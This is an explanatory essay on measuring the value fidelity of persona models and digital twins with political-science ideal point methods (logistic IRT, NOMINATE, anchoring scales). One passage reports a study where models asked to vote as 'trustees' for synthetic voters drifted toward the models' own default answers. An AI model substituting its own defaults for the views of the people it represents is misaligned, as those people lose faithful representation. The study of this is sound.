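# Measuring the value fidelity of persona models with ideal point methods

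## What it means for a persona model to be faithful to someone's values

A persona model is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person, type of person or population, called its target. The prompt may be a single line describing a 60-year-old farmer from Iowa, or it may contain hundreds of a real person's past answers. Value fidelity is how closely the persona model's choices on value-laden questions, such as whether to raise a tax or restrict abortion, match the target's choices. Political scientists have estimated legislators' positions from their votes for about half a century, and the same methods offer a way to compare a persona model with its target.

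### Who uses persona models

Survey researchers put a questionnaire to a few hundred personas to get a cheap first look at what people would say. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the hoped-for uses: testing a questionnaire before it goes to real people, exploring differences between subgroups, and simulating populations that are hard to reach. Political campaigns are also likely customers. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about simulated focus groups in which campaigns could question hundreds or thousands of invented voters. But in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

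A digital twin is a persona model of one real individual, meant to answer new questions as that person would. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, distinguish twins, which draw on extensive information about one person, from personas based on a short demographic profile. That information can be a long interview, or the more than 500 answers given by each of the 2,058 Americans in the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The polling company YouGov (2026) already promotes its own version of digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) acknowledges that every twin loses something because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

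Some developers want persona models to act for people as well as answer questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions twins that negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested agents that deliberate about policy for the people they represent. The agents reliably moved the policy towards those people's preferences, but an agent had more influence when it was instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. Most of the 746 participants in the main study would rather have joined the discussion themselves, though they preferred the agents to giving their input to a single AI model.

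A pollster can use personas that get individuals wrong as long as the errors cancel out, but an agent that votes on someone's behalf must be accurate about that person.

### Reading a position from votes

Suppose twelve households in a block of flats vote on how to spend a shared repair fund. Eleven vote to mend the front door, eight to repaint the stairwell, five to replace the lift and two to build a roof terrace. With few exceptions, the households that want the terrace also want the lift, and those that want the lift also want the stairwell repainted. A stranger who saw only the record of each household's votes could order the households from the thriftiest to the most free-spending. A household that supported the door and the repainting but opposed the lift and the terrace probably prefers a level of spending somewhere between the repainting and the lift, and that preferred level is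 its ideal point. The stranger can find it without asking anyone about their attitude to money, and can then guess how the household will vote on a new boiler, given the price. A vote on whether to allow dogs might divide the households differently, and then the ordering would not help predict it.

A roll call is a recorded vote in a legislature that shows which side each member took. Statistical models use thousands of these votes at once to place members of the US Congress along a line. Members who often vote together end up near each other, and the two ends of the line correspond roughly to what people call left and right. The models allow for occasional votes that don't fit this pattern well.

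This procedure summarizes a senator's votes without measuring whether they come from conviction, party loyalty or fear of a primary challenger. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) places 43 language models beside legislators, judges and voters, and interprets the models' positions in the same way. It uses "ideology" to mean a relatively stable pattern in the positions a model expresses, and makes no claim about beliefs or inner states. It adds that a language model has no single position to estimate, because its answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the role the prompt assigns. For measurement purposes, a model told to vote as a member of the House is a different respondent from the same model told to answer as an ordinary voter.

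The "position" of a persona model describes how one model behaves under one prompt. If the persona changes, the position should change too, and neither position is the model's "real" one. This dependence on the prompt is only a minor drawback for persona models, since people testing them want to know the effect of the prompt.

### Three questions of fidelity

The term "fidelity" often covers three different questions: whether a persona model makes the same choice as its target on each item (a vote or survey question), whether it has the same overall position, and whether a set of personas has the same spread of positions as the population it represents. Perfect agreement on every item would mean the answer to all three is yes. When agreement is imperfect, a model can do well on one criterion and poorly on another, and improving one sometimes worsens another.

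*The Delegate Paradox*, by Ahler and Broockman, gives a small example with real people. In a 2009 survey, five residents of Adam Schiff's House district in California said how they would have voted on five bills that Congress also voted on. They were the middle five of the district's respondents when ranked by overall left-right position. L marks the liberal side and C the conservative side.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Schiff | Imaginary moderate |
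|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledbetter Act (equal pay) | L | L | C | L | L | L | L |
| Children's health insurance | L | L | L | L | C | L | L |
| Economic stimulus | L | C | L | C | L | L | C |
| Clean energy | C | L | L | C | L | L | L |
| Obamacare | L | L | L | L | C | L | L |
| Share of liberal choices | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Schiff agrees with the voters more often than the imaginary moderate does, even though Schiff looks like an extremist when judged by average position. The voters' average share of liberal choices is 0.72, which is 0.28 away from Schiff's 1.0 and only 0.08 away from the moderate's share. Across all 25 pairings of a voter with a bill, Schiff's vote matches the voter's in 72% of cases. Ahler and Broockman report 64% for the moderate, but the votes in their table give 17 matches out of 25, or 68%, which is still below Schiff's rate. The moderate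 is closer to the voters' average only because the moderate opposes a stimulus that most of them supported.

Suppose someone builds a persona model of Voter 1. If the model answers exactly as Voter 2 did, its position matches Voter 1's exactly, but it gets two of the five bills wrong. If it takes the liberal side every time, it gets only one bill wrong but looks more extreme than Voter 1. Anyone who reports a single fidelity score has to decide which of these personas is better.

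In Ahler and Broockman's experiments, most citizens rejected representatives who were nearer to them in overall ideology but matched them on fewer issues. That is a strong reason to care about agreement on single items when an agent acts for somebody. Position is also useful, because single answers are noisy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variation in how far each person's answer lay from the average answer to that question, 38.8% was noise that did not carry over to the second occasion. A position is estimated from many answers, so some of this noise averages out, and it can also be used to predict answers to questions the person has not been asked.

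Item agreement can also overstate fidelity. Where most people give the same answer, a persona that always gives the popular answer will agree with nearly everyone while using no information about any of them. Ahn and colleagues compared language models' predictions in four datasets with a baseline that gives every participant the average human answer to the question. The baseline was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires, where models with a low average error often stayed close to generic expectations about how people score. Models may capture individual differences better in politics. The model that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people on ten questions about support for policies,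 but less than a hundredth on 29 other questions.

A persona model can match the spread of human answers while misrepresenting the individuals. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly reassigning a set of synthetic answers with the human distribution would preserve that distribution but remove all information about who holds which view. Ahn and colleagues found something similar in practice. Further training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread of its predictions on a question from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but reduced the question-specific signal about individuals that it recovered by more than half. Tuning a model for realistic variety can therefore make its individual personas less accurate.

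A realistic spread of answers to each question does not guarantee a realistic spread of positions either, because positions depend on which answers go together in the same person. Jia and colleagues built personas of Dutch panel members from their earlier survey answers. The personas' answers to each question came closer to the human distribution than those of a model with no personal information. But when the researchers clustered the personas by their answers, the clusters bore almost no relation to those of the real people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the Pew report, reports that synthetic respondents also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. This suggests that the synthetic groups are too far apart and have too little disagreement within them.

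Most published tests don't compare predictions with individual people's answers. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only whether the average answer to each question was accurate, 11 also checked the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

### What the persona should be faithful to

All this assumes there is a known answer for the persona model to match. For a legislator, the obvious candidate is the voting record. For most other people it is stated preferences, usually survey answers, and a careful test holds some of them back. Jia and colleagues, for example, built their personas from answers given before 2023 and scored them on the same people's later answers. A more ambitious target is a person's considered interests, meaning what would serve them in the long run or what they would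 choose if they knew more.

The choice between these targets repeats an old dispute about political representation. *Political Representation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed preferences, from trustees, who follow their own understanding of the best course of action. The entry links the delegate view most strongly with James Madison. The famous statement of the trustee view is Burke's 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. After a fellow candidate endorsed binding instructions from voters, Burke replied that a representative owes the voters his judgment as well as his industry, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion."

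A delegate persona is faithful when it votes as the person would, but a trustee persona may be fulfilling its role even when it votes the other way. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles on the same hundred invented voter profiles. In the delegate role, the model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee role, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no, over shorter and longer periods, and the researchers chose the vote with the higher weighted total. Averaged over four models, support for more immigration into the United States was 59% among delegates and 92% among trustees that gave the most weight to the long term.

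Much of that shift was towards the models' own default answers. On contested policies, votes cast for Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time under the delegate role and nearly 62% under the long-term trustee role, while for Democratic profiles the figure fell from 92% to 86%. On questions where experts largely agree, trustee votes generally moved towards the expert view, which was also the models' default. The profiles were synthetic and the models are now old, so nobody can say whether either role served a real voter. The experiment does show that a model asked to judge what is good for a person can easily end up giving its own default answer.

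A representative can also combine the two roles. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose argument the encyclopedia entry summarises, distinguishes whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment they rely on, and how far they respond to sanctions. An agent could take its goals from its user and still rely on its own judgment about which policy would achieve them. Prabhu's agents might do this, since one of their purposes is to contribute on technical topics their users have not studied. On those topics, the user may have stated no preference to compare with the agent's vote.

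### Choices and rubrics

One way to measure fidelity is to give the persona model the same items that the target has answered, record which side it takes on each, and infer a position for both from their answers. The same data also give the simple agreement rate, the share of items on which the two choose the same side, but this measures something different from how close their inferred positions are. This approach suits a persona model meant to act as a delegate, because it relies on choices the target has actually made. Testing a model meant to act as a trustee would require rarer data, such as a record of how people vote after they have studied an issue.

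The other way is to let the persona model write freely and have a human or machine judge grade the response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. For a persona of a particular senator, one criterion might be whether the response gives costs to small businesses as much weight as the senator usually does. The judge can assess reasons, priorities and tone, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't show. This matters because a persona model can vote as its target would, but for reasons the target would reject. However, the grade depends on the judge's own picture of the target. If the judge is another language model, that picture may be the same stereotype the persona model drew on.

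## How votes are turned into positions

A stranger could rank the households in the block of flats because most of them backed every project up to a certain price and opposed the rest. Legislators' votes follow such a pattern less closely, so political scientists work with the probability of a yes vote. Their usual model assumes that a voter compares the two possible outcomes and tends to choose the one nearer to their own position.

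### From two distances to a probability

Suppose the households vote on the lift, and the fund will spend £6,000 this year if the vote passes and £2,000 if it fails. One household wants the fund to spend £5,000. In thousands of pounds, its ideal point θ is 5, the yes outcome ζ is 6 and the no outcome ψ is 2. Under quadratic utility, the household's loss from an outcome is the squared distance between the outcome and θ. Its loss is (5 − 6)² = 1 from a yes and (5 − 2)² = 9 from a no, so a yes reduces its loss by 8 compared with a no.

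For any voter, the lead of yes over no is

(θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)(θ − (ζ + ψ)/2)

The θ² terms cancel, so the lead is a straight line in θ. It is zero at the cutpoint c, the midpoint of the two outcomes, which here is £4,000.

Households don't vote on price alone. The model therefore adds a random amount to the utility of each outcome, to stand for everything else that might matter, such as a persuasive neighbour or a bad knee. If both random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same scale s, the difference between them follows a logistic distribution. The probability of a yes is then

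P(yes) = logistic(β(θ − c)), with β = 2(ζ − ψ)/s and c = (ζ + ψ)/2

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With s = 4, β is 2. The household that wants to spend £5,000 votes yes with probability 0.88, one that wants £4,500 with probability 0.73, and one at the cutpoint with probability 0.5.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the model this way in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*. The model is the same as the two-parameter logistic model from educational testing, a standard form of item response theory (IRT). In a test, θ is a pupil's ability and c is the difficulty of a question. Normally distributed errors lead to a very similar curve, the probit.

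The discrimination β measures how sharply a vote divides people around its cutpoint. When β is large, nearly everyone on one side votes yes and nearly everyone on the other side votes no. When β is zero, position does not affect the vote. When β is negative, people lower on the scale are more likely to vote yes. β depends on the ratio of the distance between the two policies to the amount of noise, so policies that are far apart with a lot of noise can produce the same voting pattern as close policies with little noise. Under this model, a voting record is therefore enough to locate the midpoint between the two policies, but not the policies themselves.

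If the flats also vote about dogs, one number per household may not be enough. In several dimensions θ, ζ and ψ become lists of coordinates, and the model becomes

P(yes) = logistic(β·θ − α), with β = 2(ζ − ψ)/s and α = (ζ·ζ − ψ·ψ)/s

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. The voters for whom β·θ equals α are indifferent, and in two dimensions they lie on a straight line that cuts the map in two. Lewis and Poole (2003), in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap*, show what this means geometrically. Draw a line through the two outcomes and move each voter to the nearest point on it. Only the voter's place along that line affects the vote, so each vote is still one-dimensional, but different votes can run in different directions.

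### Estimating people and votes together

The analyst must estimate θ, β and c using only a table of who voted which way. A one-dimensional model of the US Senate of 1997–98 has 1,168 unknowns: one position for each of 100 senators and two parameters for each of 534 votes (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004, *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*).

Finding β and c for each vote would be an ordinary regression if the positions were known, and so would finding each position if β and c were known. Estimation methods therefore alternate between the two steps until the estimates stop changing. They search for values that make the observed votes probable, assuming that people's votes are independent of each other once their positions are taken into account. Party discipline can violate this assumption. The analyst also has to fix the scale, for instance by giving the positions a mean of 0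 and a standard deviation of 1, because adding the same amount to every θ and every c changes no probability.

Clinton and colleagues estimate the model with Bayesian methods, which start with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown before any votes are seen, and use the votes to update it to a posterior. A simulation alternates thousands of times between drawing values for the voters and drawing values for the votes, and each round yields one plausible set of values for all the unknowns. The share of rounds in which a statement about the unknowns is true estimates the probability of that statement.

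This makes it easy to ask questions about combinations of positions. In the Senate of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues gave Susan Collins a 98% probability of being the 50th senator from the left. They could not identify the 33rd, whose vote matters for overriding a liberal president's veto, because 22 senators had a discernible chance of being in that place. But they could estimate quite precisely where on the scale the 33rd senator stood. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate the probability that a senator lies in a given region. It gives a 99.6% probability that Jorge Enrique Robledo's position is below −1, while 50 of the 144 senators can't be distinguished from zero.

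The analyst can run the same procedure on a persona model and its target, subtracting the target's position from the persona's in each round. The collected differences show how large the gap is likely to be. This is better than combining two separately reported standard errors as if they were independent, because the persona and the target have answered the same items. An error in an item's cutpoint therefore tends to shift both estimates in the same direction, and some of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

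Estimated positions depend somewhat on the prior, especially for people with short or extreme records. The magazine *National Journal* named Barack Obama the most liberal senator of 2007 based on 99 selected votes, of which he had cast 66. *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* (Clinton and Jackman, 2009) reanalysed those votes with four priors for the vote parameters. Obama's estimated position moved from −1.37 under the tightest prior to −1.84 under the loosest, and its posterior standard deviation rose from 0.24 to 0.47. The probability that he was the most liberal senator never exceeded 0.23. John McCain had cast only 44 of the votes, but his rank hardly changed because his record was less extreme.

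Without a prior, someone who always votes on the same side of the scale has no finite estimated position, because moving the estimate further out always makes their voting record more probable. This would often happen with persona models that answer every question like a party loyalist. A prior makes the estimate finite, but how extreme it is then depends partly on which prior the analyst chooses.

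### NOMINATE and Optimal Classification

In NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, voters also compare two distances, but with a different utility function. The value of an outcome at distance d is B·exp(−w²d²/2), where B sets how much distance matters relative to noise and w sets how quickly value falls with distance. This utility function is called Gaussian because it has the bell shape of a normal curve.

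The Gaussian and quadratic utility curves are nearly identical close to the ideal point but diverge far from it. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, give the example of a legislator who wants no new fighter jets. Under quadratic utility, the legislator cares far more about the choice between 1,000 and 998 jets (a utility difference of 3,996) than about the choice between 60 and 58 (a difference of 236). Under Gaussian utility, the legislator is nearly indifferent between 1,000 and 998. As both options move further from the ideal point, the probability of choosing the nearer one approaches 1 under quadratic utility and one half under Gaussian utility.

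I think most people would side with the bell curve here, and so do the votes.

 

Carroll and colleagues fitted a model with a mixing parameter that runs from 0 (purely quadratic) to 1 (purely Gaussian). They estimated it at 0.996 for the Senate of 2005–06 and close to 1 for most US Congresses, the European Parliament and the Supreme Court. An earlier attempt, with only nine justices and 213 cases, had too little data to distinguish the two curves, and the same would probably be true of a persona test with a few dozen questions.

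The choice rarely affects the positions much. In the House of 1999–2000, the estimates of Clinton and colleagues correlated at 0.996 with those of W-NOMINATE, a version of the method for a single legislature. The differences are largest at the extremes and in small datasets. W-NOMINATE confines positions to the range from −1 to 1, and when Clinton and Jackman applied it to the 99 votes from 2007, it placed 15 senators exactly on the boundary. Debbie Stabenow's position was −0.91 with a standard error of 1.01, about half the length of the scale.

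Optimal Classification, a later method by Poole, assumes no particular distribution for the errors, so it can't go wrong by assuming the wrong one. It assumes that voters prefer nearer outcomes and looks for the arrangement of voters and cutpoints that classifies the most votes correctly. In one dimension, the result is a rank order of the voters. Trying every order is impractical, since 50 legislators can be ranked in about 1.5 × 10^64 ways even if left and right are interchangeable. Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works In One Dimension* describes a program that instead starts from a reasonable order, finds the best cutpoints for it, uses those to improve the order, and repeats. The method counts a near miss and a large departure as one error each. It also supplies no probabilities from which to calculate a standard error, so it is a poor choice for deciding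 whether a persona's gap from its target could be due to chance.

### How much each vote reveals

The logistic model does supply those probabilities. Write p for the probability of a yes on an item. The item's information about a person at θ is

I(θ) = β²p(1 − p)

Information is the curvature of the log-likelihood, or how quickly the fit worsens as the estimate moves away from its best value. It adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total. An item is most informative when its cutpoint is at the person's position, where p is one half. With β = 2, such an item contributes 1 unit of information, while an item with its cutpoint 2.5 units away contributes only 0.03. For example, committed socialists would nearly all oppose privatising the fire brigade, so a question about it reveals very little about how their positions differ.

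The formula treats β and c as known. Early versions of NOMINATE made the same simplification and reported standard errors that were probably too small. Lewis and Poole instead calculated standard errors with a parametric bootstrap. They estimated the model, used its probabilities to generate 1,000 artificial voting records, estimated the positions again from each record, and measured how much the estimates varied. The standard errors on the main dimension were mostly between 0.03 and 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1.

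The bootstrap is slow because it runs the estimation a thousand times. Seo and colleagues approximate the information matrix directly, allowing for uncertainty about the votes' parameters, and get standard errors that closely match the bootstrap's. In simulations with 400 legislators and 1,000 votes, their 95% intervals contained the true position about 95% of the time. The standard errors were larger for legislators with more extreme positions and for those who had missed more votes. They were generally smaller than the Bayesian ones, which also reflect the prior, so a persona can look more clearly different from its target under one method than the other. There is no mathematical proof yet that the method works in general, but its speed would help anyone comparing hundreds of personas under many prompts.

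### Five votes and two personas

Suppose five votes have cutpoints at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, estimated from many other people's votes, and each has β = 2. The target votes yes on the first two and no on the rest. Persona A differs from the target on the third vote, and Persona B differs on the second and third.

| Cutpoint | Target | Persona A | Persona B | P(yes) at θ = −0.5 | Information at θ = −0.5 |
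|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| −1 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 1 | No | No | No | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 2 | No | No | No | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of yes votes equals the actual number. If the votes had different discriminations, each would count in proportion to its β. At θ = −0.5, the yes probabilities add up to 2.01. The target voted yes twice, so its estimated θ is about −0.5. The information adds up to 1.96, which gives a standard error of 1/√1.96 ≈ 0.71.

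Persona A agrees with the target on 80% of the votes, but its three yes votes put it at about +0.5. Persona B agrees on only 60%, but it has two yes votes, as the target does, and gets the same estimate. Its record is unusual for that position, since it opposes an item it should favour and favours one it should oppose. Under the model, the target's record is 7.4 times as probable as Persona B's at any θ. With the cutpoints held fixed, Optimal Classification would place Persona B either between −2 and −1 or between 0 and 1, because those positions get only one of its votes wrong, while the target's position gets two wrong.

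Five votes are too few to tell whether Persona A is further from the target than Persona B. The gap between Persona A and the target is about 1.0, with a standard error of √(0.71² + 0.71²) ≈ 1.0. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 3, which includes zero.

Now suppose there are 200 votes, with forty at each cutpoint, and the shares of yes votes stay the same. Information grows forty-fold, so the standard error of the gap shrinks by a factor of √40 ≈ 6.3, to 0.16. The interval for Persona A becomes 0.7 to 1.3, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. About 20 votes would be just enough to distinguish a gap of 1.0 from zero, but a gap of 0.2 would require nearly 500.

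The 200 votes have to be on different questions. Asking a persona model the same five questions forty times shows how much its answers vary from run to run, but not how it would answer other questions. If the model gave the same answers every time, its position would seem very precise even though it was based on only five questions.

The agreement rate also distinguishes poorly between positions on these five votes. If two voters both stand at −0.5 and their random errors are independent, their expected agreement rate is 80%. If one of them stands at +0.5 instead, it falls only to 74%. Persona A's 80% is therefore typical of a persona with exactly the right position. Over 200 votes, a rate well above 80% would suggest that a persona had captured some of the target's views on particular issues as well as the general position. Persona B's 60%, if it held over 200 votes, would be far too low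 to attribute to chance and would show that the persona was getting particular issues wrong despite its perfect θ.

### Measures of fidelity based on position

The simplest measure is the gap, D = θ(persona) − θ(target), reported with its 95% interval. The sign of D shows the direction of the error, so averaging D over many personas can reveal whether a model shifts them to the left overall. The average absolute value of D shows how far off the personas typically are, although noise alone keeps this average above zero.

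A very short test will nearly always produce an interval that includes zero, so such an interval does not establish that a persona is faithful. A better measure of faithfulness is the probability that the gap is smaller than a tolerance τ chosen in advance, P(|D| < τ). One way to choose τ is by its effect on votes. With β = 2, a gap of 0.5 changes the probability of a yes by at most 24 percentage points on any item. The calculations in the table below use τ = 0.5, assume normally distributed errors and estimate positions from the votes alone.

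| Persona | Number of votes | Agreement | Gap D | 95% interval | Probability that the gap is under 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80% | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 24% |
| B | 5 | 60% | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 | 38% |
| A | 200 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | under 0.1% |
| B | 200 | 60% | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 99.8% |

After five votes, Persona B and the target have the same estimated position, but their true positions probably differ by more than 0.5. A prior can hide this uncertainty. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each position, the estimates for the target and Persona A move inwards to about −0.34 and +0.34, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7 although no votes have changed. Short tests can therefore make personas look more faithful than they are, so anyone reporting D should also report the prior.

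The Wasserstein distance between the personas' positions and those of real people is one suitable measure for a simulated population. With equal numbers of people and personas, it is the average distance within pairs formed by ranking each group by θ and matching people to personas of the same rank. It does not depend on which persona was meant to represent which person. If four people have positions −2, −1, 1 and 2, and four personas have positions −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, both groups have an average position of 0, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 1.0.

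Measurement error also affects this comparison, because it makes estimates based on the votes alone more spread out than the true positions. In the five-vote test, the error variance is about 0.5, half the variance of a population with a standard deviation of 1. People and personas should therefore answer the same items, and their positions should be estimated with the same method. Even two random samples of real people will be some distance apart, and that distance is a sensible benchmark for the personas.

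### Items on which everyone agrees

Suppose five items are added to the five-vote test, and every human and persona votes yes on all of them. Persona A's agreement with the target rises from 80% to 90% and Persona B's rises from 60% to 80%, but the estimated positions do not change.

When every respondent votes yes, the cutpoint could be anywhere far enough below all of their positions. The model can then give each respondent a probability p of voting yes that is nearly 1, so p(1 − p) is nearly zero and the item adds almost no information about anyone's position. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues discarded 2,952 unanimous Supreme Court decisions out of 7,285 before estimating the justices' positions.

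Lopsided votes are useful because even a few dissenters help to locate the people near them. W-NOMINATE excludes very lopsided votes, so it used only 871 roll calls from the House of 1999–2000. Clinton and colleagues kept all 1,073 votes that weren't unanimous and could draw finer distinctions among the most liberal Democrats. A test of personas with extreme targets therefore needs some items on which only a few people dissent.

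If every person surveyed opposes a policy and the persona supports it, the persona is obviously wrong, but the unanimous human answers provide no finite cutpoint for converting that mistake into a distance. Reporting the agreement rate on unanimous items separately would make such mistakes visible.

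## Anchoring: putting people and models on one scale

In the five-vote example, Persona A's gap of 1.0 from its target depended on cutpoints estimated from other people's votes. Those cutpoints gave the scale an origin, a unit and a direction. The answers of a persona and its target don't provide these, so the analyst has to get them elsewhere, and some ways of doing so distort the comparison.

### What the votes leave open

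The logistic model predicts votes from β(θ − c), and many combinations of β, θ and c give the same product. The household that wanted the repair fund to spend £5,000 had θ = 5, and the lift vote had c = 4 and β = 2. Here are the same household and vote on three other scales.

| Scale | θ | c | β | β(θ − c) | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of pounds | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Shifted by 10 | 15 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
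| Stretched (pounds) | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Flipped | −5 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 0.88 |

In general, an analyst can choose any number a and any b except zero, replace every θ with a + bθ, every c with a + bc and every β with β/b, and predict exactly the same votes:

(β/b)((a + bθ) − (a + bc)) = β(θ − c)

A negative b swaps left and right. More data can't help, because every possible voting record is equally probable on all of these scales.

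The gap D between a persona and its target changes with the scale. Doubling the scale doubles D, so the tolerance τ has to double too. The product βD stays the same, except that its sign changes if the scale is reversed. Two studies that both report a gap of 0.5 may therefore describe errors of very different sizes unless they use the same scale or convert the gap into a change in the probability of a yes.

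With two dimensions, the analyst can also rotate the map. The probability of a yes depends on β·θ − α, and rotating every voter's position θ and every vote's β by the same angle leaves β·θ unchanged. For example, a household at (1, 0) and a vote with β = (2, 0) give a product of 2. After a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (0, 2), and the product is still 2. But an axis that measured spending before a rotation may measure a mixture of spending and dogs after it.

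In d dimensions, the analyst can rotate the positions, or multiply them by any other invertible d × d matrix, and compensate in the β values. This leaves d² numbers undetermined, and the freedom to shift the origin leaves another d. The positions therefore need d² + d = d(d + 1) independent constraints, a count that Clinton and colleagues take from a 2003 derivation by Rivers. One dimension needs two constraints, such as putting the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Two dimensions need six, which the analyst can supply by fixing both coordinates of three legislators who don't lie on a straight line.

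Giving the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 also counts as two constraints in one dimension, but it doesn't settle which end is left. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, settles this by starting the simulation with Democrats on the left and Republicans on the right. A long congressional record keeps the two mirror-image solutions so far apart that the simulation never crosses from one to the other. A short persona test may not keep them far enough apart, so it is safer to fix the direction outright. If the simulation does wander between the two solutions, each position and its mirror image average to zero, which makes every person and model look moderate.

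Jackman counts eight equivalent versions of a two-dimensional map, because the analyst can reverse either axis and swap the two. If nothing else fixes the axes, they can also be rotated to any angle without changing the fit. Jackman prefers to fix them by constraining votes instead of people. Requiring the lift vote to have a positive discrimination on the first axis and none on the second makes the first axis about money. The second axis can still flip, so a constraint on the dog vote is needed to fix its direction. This approach should suit persona tests, since it is usually easier to say what a question is about than where a person stands in two dimensions.

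### Anchors and bridges

An anchor is a respondent or item whose value the analyst fixes to set the scale. In one dimension, fixing the positions of two people doesn't change any predicted vote. Fixing a third adds an assumption that may be false, for example that a certain senator stands exactly halfway between Kennedy and Helms. The best anchors are far apart and have long records, because any error in their relative positions affects everyone else's. For a test of fidelity, they should also be people, because a scale anchored on a language model would change whenever the developer updated the model. Anyone who places models on the same scale as legislators and voters, as Aldahoul and colleagues did with 43 models, has to choose anchors.

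Two groups can be compared on one scale only if they have some people or items in common. Anchoring each group separately is not enough. Suppose senators have voted on 500 bills and voters have answered 40 unrelated survey questions. *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?* (Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013) shows that the analyst can shift and stretch the senators' scale by any amount without affecting the fit to the voters' answers.

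Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, link the US House and Senate through 650 people who served in both. They give each legislator one position for a whole career, so their scale can't show whether moving to the Senate changed anybody's position. Doing the same for persona models would mean treating each persona and its target as one respondent, which assumes the fidelity that the test is meant to measure.

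Bridging items are questions that both groups answer. Bafumi and Herron used them to put American voters, the president and members of Congress on one scale. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation*, a study of Latin America, links 11,245 survey respondents in eighteen countries through their ratings of leaders known across the region, such as Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama.

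A single bridging item is arithmetically enough. Suppose an item has c = 1 and β = 2 on a scale estimated from people, and c = 0 and β = 4 on a scale estimated from models. To convert a model's position to the human scale, the analyst looks for a and b in

θ(human scale) = a + b × θ(model scale)

The discriminations give b = 4/2 = 2, and the cutpoints give a = 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. A model at 0.5 on its own scale is therefore at 2 on the human scale. But some a and b will match almost any pair of values, so we can't tell from this item whether people and models respond to it differently.

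A second item can test the conversion. If its cutpoint for people is −1 and its β is 2, the conversion implies a cutpoint of −1 and a β of 4 for the models. If the models' cutpoint is instead 0.5, at least one of the two items works differently for people and models, but we can't tell which from these numbers.

### Fixed items or joint estimation

In a fixed-item design, the analyst estimates every c and β from human answers alone, holds them fixed, and then finds the θ that best fits each model's answers. One model's position therefore doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. Because the human estimates of c and β are uncertain, the analyst should repeat the placement with many draws from their posterior. Otherwise the models' standard errors will be too small.

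A joint design estimates people and models together, so the responses of both influence the item parameters. With thousands of people and three models, the result will hardly differ from that of a fixed-item design. With a hundred people and several thousand personas generated by one model, the item parameters will mostly reflect how that model answers.

Suppose a question about rationing meat barely separates left from right among people (β = 0.2) but separates them sharply among personas (β = 3). Two people answer it differently but agree on ten other questions, each with β = 2 and a cutpoint near their position. On the human scale, they are about 0.02 apart. If the personas outnumber the people enough to push the joint estimate of β to 3, the same answers place the two people about 0.24 apart.

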